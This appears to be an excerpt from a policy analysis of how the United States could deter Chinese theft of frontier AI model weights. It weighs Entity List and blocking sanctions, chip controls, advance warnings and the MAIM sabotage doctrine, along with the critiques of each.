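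The government would also have a stronger legal case against a thief than it has against distillers. If it left one theft unpunished, it would risk the thief returning to steal the next, more capable model.

The main reason to expect restraint from the United States is its trade truce with China, which could again restrict exports of rare earths. Just Security, which favours heavy penalties, acknowledges that the United States has no meaningful capacity to separate the heavier rare earths and little protection against a long cut-off.

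The victim may also prefer to say nothing. An AI company that admits its best model was stolen may alarm its customers and investors, and the government would have its usual reasons to protect its intelligence sources and tolerate spying.

If a Chinese theft of model weights became public, the American response would probably be harsher than the one to Salt Typhoon, because the loss would be easier to explain to voters and the victim would be a powerful company. But imposing a penalty of several billion dollars would mean accepting the kind of retaliation that Washington has been trying to avoid since October 2025. The United States has few penalties left to threaten Russia and North Korea with.

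### Can a threat made in advance be credible?

A threat has to influence the thief before the theft. Once the weights are stolen, carrying out the threat would not recover them and would have some downside for the victim's government, so the thief may reasonably expect that government to back down.

MIRI lists seven conditions for successful deterrence, which it uses to assess threats against rival AI projects. Deterring the theft of weights easily meets some of them. A government can state clearly that it forbids copying weights, and any theft crosses that line. The United States can also seriously harm companies that depend on dollars or American technology.

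Other conditions are harder to meet. The victim has to notice the theft, the thief has to believe that the government is willing to act, and the penalty has to outweigh the gain. The thief's leaders also have to respond to penalties at all. With China, the biggest problem is probably doubt that the United States is willing to act. Obama's threat of sanctions in 2015 helped produce a written promise, but the United States has since prepared or threatened sanctions several times without imposing them.

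CNAS recommends telling Beijing and the Chinese developers in advance what conduct would bring sanctions and what would make them more severe. A warning would remove any excuse that the rules were unclear, though it wouldn't prove that the United States would enforce them. A law that required a penalty would be more convincing, but the trade-secrets act and the proposed Model Theft Act both let the President avoid imposing the heaviest penalties.

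### Proposals written for distillers

IAPS, CNAS, Just Security and Fedasiuk have all proposed heavier penalties for copying American AI, but all four were writing only about distillation. Their basic complaint fits the formula well, since IAPS calls the distillers' expected cost "trivial" compared with the value of what they take. But some of their remedies would work much less well against someone who already had the weights.

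All four support using the Entity List in some form. Just Security proposes listing DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax first, while CNAS proposes listing the foreign resellers that hide where distillers' requests come from. Companies can get around a listing by setting up new subsidiaries that it doesn't cover, which some listed Chinese technology companies have done within weeks, according to research that Just Security cites. The Commerce Department adopted a rule that would automatically extend a listing to any subsidiary at least half owned by the listed company, but suspended it until November 2026 as part of the trade truce.

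CNAS and Just Security also propose that the President use emergency powers to stop American cloud companies from serving named Chinese developers. CNAS would extend the ban to answers from AI models. That would stop a distiller from collecting more training data, but a thief with its own copy of the model doesn't need those answers.

Blocking sanctions, which freeze a company's assets and bar Americans from dealing with it, would be the heaviest financial penalty. Just Security proposes reserving them for developers that keep distilling after lighter penalties. The sanctions would automatically cover any company at least half owned by a sanctioned developer, and foreign cloud companies that kept serving that developer could be sanctioned too. CNAS recommends sanctioning the resellers first. IAPS suggests using the trade-secrets act. Just Security considers that act legally riskier against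 distillers, but it would suit cases of stolen weights much better.

Blocking sanctions could badly hurt a developer that sells abroad. Fedasiuk points out that Chinese developers are competing for Western business customers, whom they could lose. An army that ran the stolen model on its own computers would have no such customers. The United States could punish companies that received the weights from the army, but it would first have to identify them. Fedasiuk wants an independent American body to check accusations of distillation, since most of the evidence so far has come from the companies making the accusations. If weights were stolen, investigators might be able to compare the original model with the suspect's, provided they could get access to it.

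Fedasiuk accepts that sanctions will not stop a determined developer, but he expects them to push distillers towards slower, more expensive and smaller operations. That would be a real success against distillation, which can take millions of exchanges with a model, but it would achieve much less against the theft of weights, because a thief has to succeed only once.

Limits on computing power would apply better to weight theft. CNAS and IAPS both want chip controls to be part of the response to distillation, and such controls would also reduce what a thief could do with stolen weights. The November 2026 rule on rented chips may already restrict Chinese companies in this way. These limits work even if nobody detects the theft or is willing to punish it.

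Chip controls apply whether or not a country steals model weights, so they don't deter theft. They may even make it more attractive to a country that has enough chips to run a leading model but not enough to train one. A Chinese intelligence service with access to a few good data centres is probably in that position. But a company hoping to sell AI worldwide would still find the chip shortage a serious obstacle after the theft.

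### The threat of sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a much harsher threat in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They think that if one state tried to dominate the others by building a vastly superhuman AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it could succeed. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. The sabotage could begin with secret interference and escalate through open cyberattacks to physical attacks on data centres.

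In their scheme, stealing a rival's weights is one of the hostile acts a state might use against a dangerous project, and they did not design the threat to prevent it. A victim of theft could adapt the idea by threatening to disable the data centres that ran its stolen model. This would be deterrence by denial, and it would not depend on banks or allies.

States have sabotaged one another's most important projects before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) mentions American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and Allied sabotage of Germany's nuclear research in the Second World War. Supporters of MAIM also argue that the stakes make the threat of sabotage believable. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, the only state with superhuman AI might be able to undermine its rivals' nuclear deterrents, so they would have a strong incentive to threaten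 sabotage.

MIRI doubts that sabotage could do more than slow an AI project down. Even Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI developers can restore a damaged model from a saved copy, and their chips may be spread across many sites. Stolen weights would be even harder to sabotage, because the thief could keep spare copies offline and run the model on a small fraction of the chips needed to train it.

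The victim would also have to know where the thief was running the model. Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that MAIM lacks the features that made nuclear deterrence effective, because states can't see much of each other's AI development, may not know who sabotaged them and may be unable to retaliate. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* also identifies the difficulty of observing rivals as a central weakness. A military laboratory running a stolen model in secret would be especially hard to find.

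If secret sabotage failed, the victim might be able to threaten only open attacks. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very hard to sabotage, MAIM would depend entirely on the threat of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. Such a threat is even less believable as a response to theft, because the thief would have caught up with the victim without overtaking it, and the victim would still have its own copy of the model. A government might risk war to stop a rival from dominating it, but it would have much less reason to risk war over the loss of a seven- or eight-month lead.
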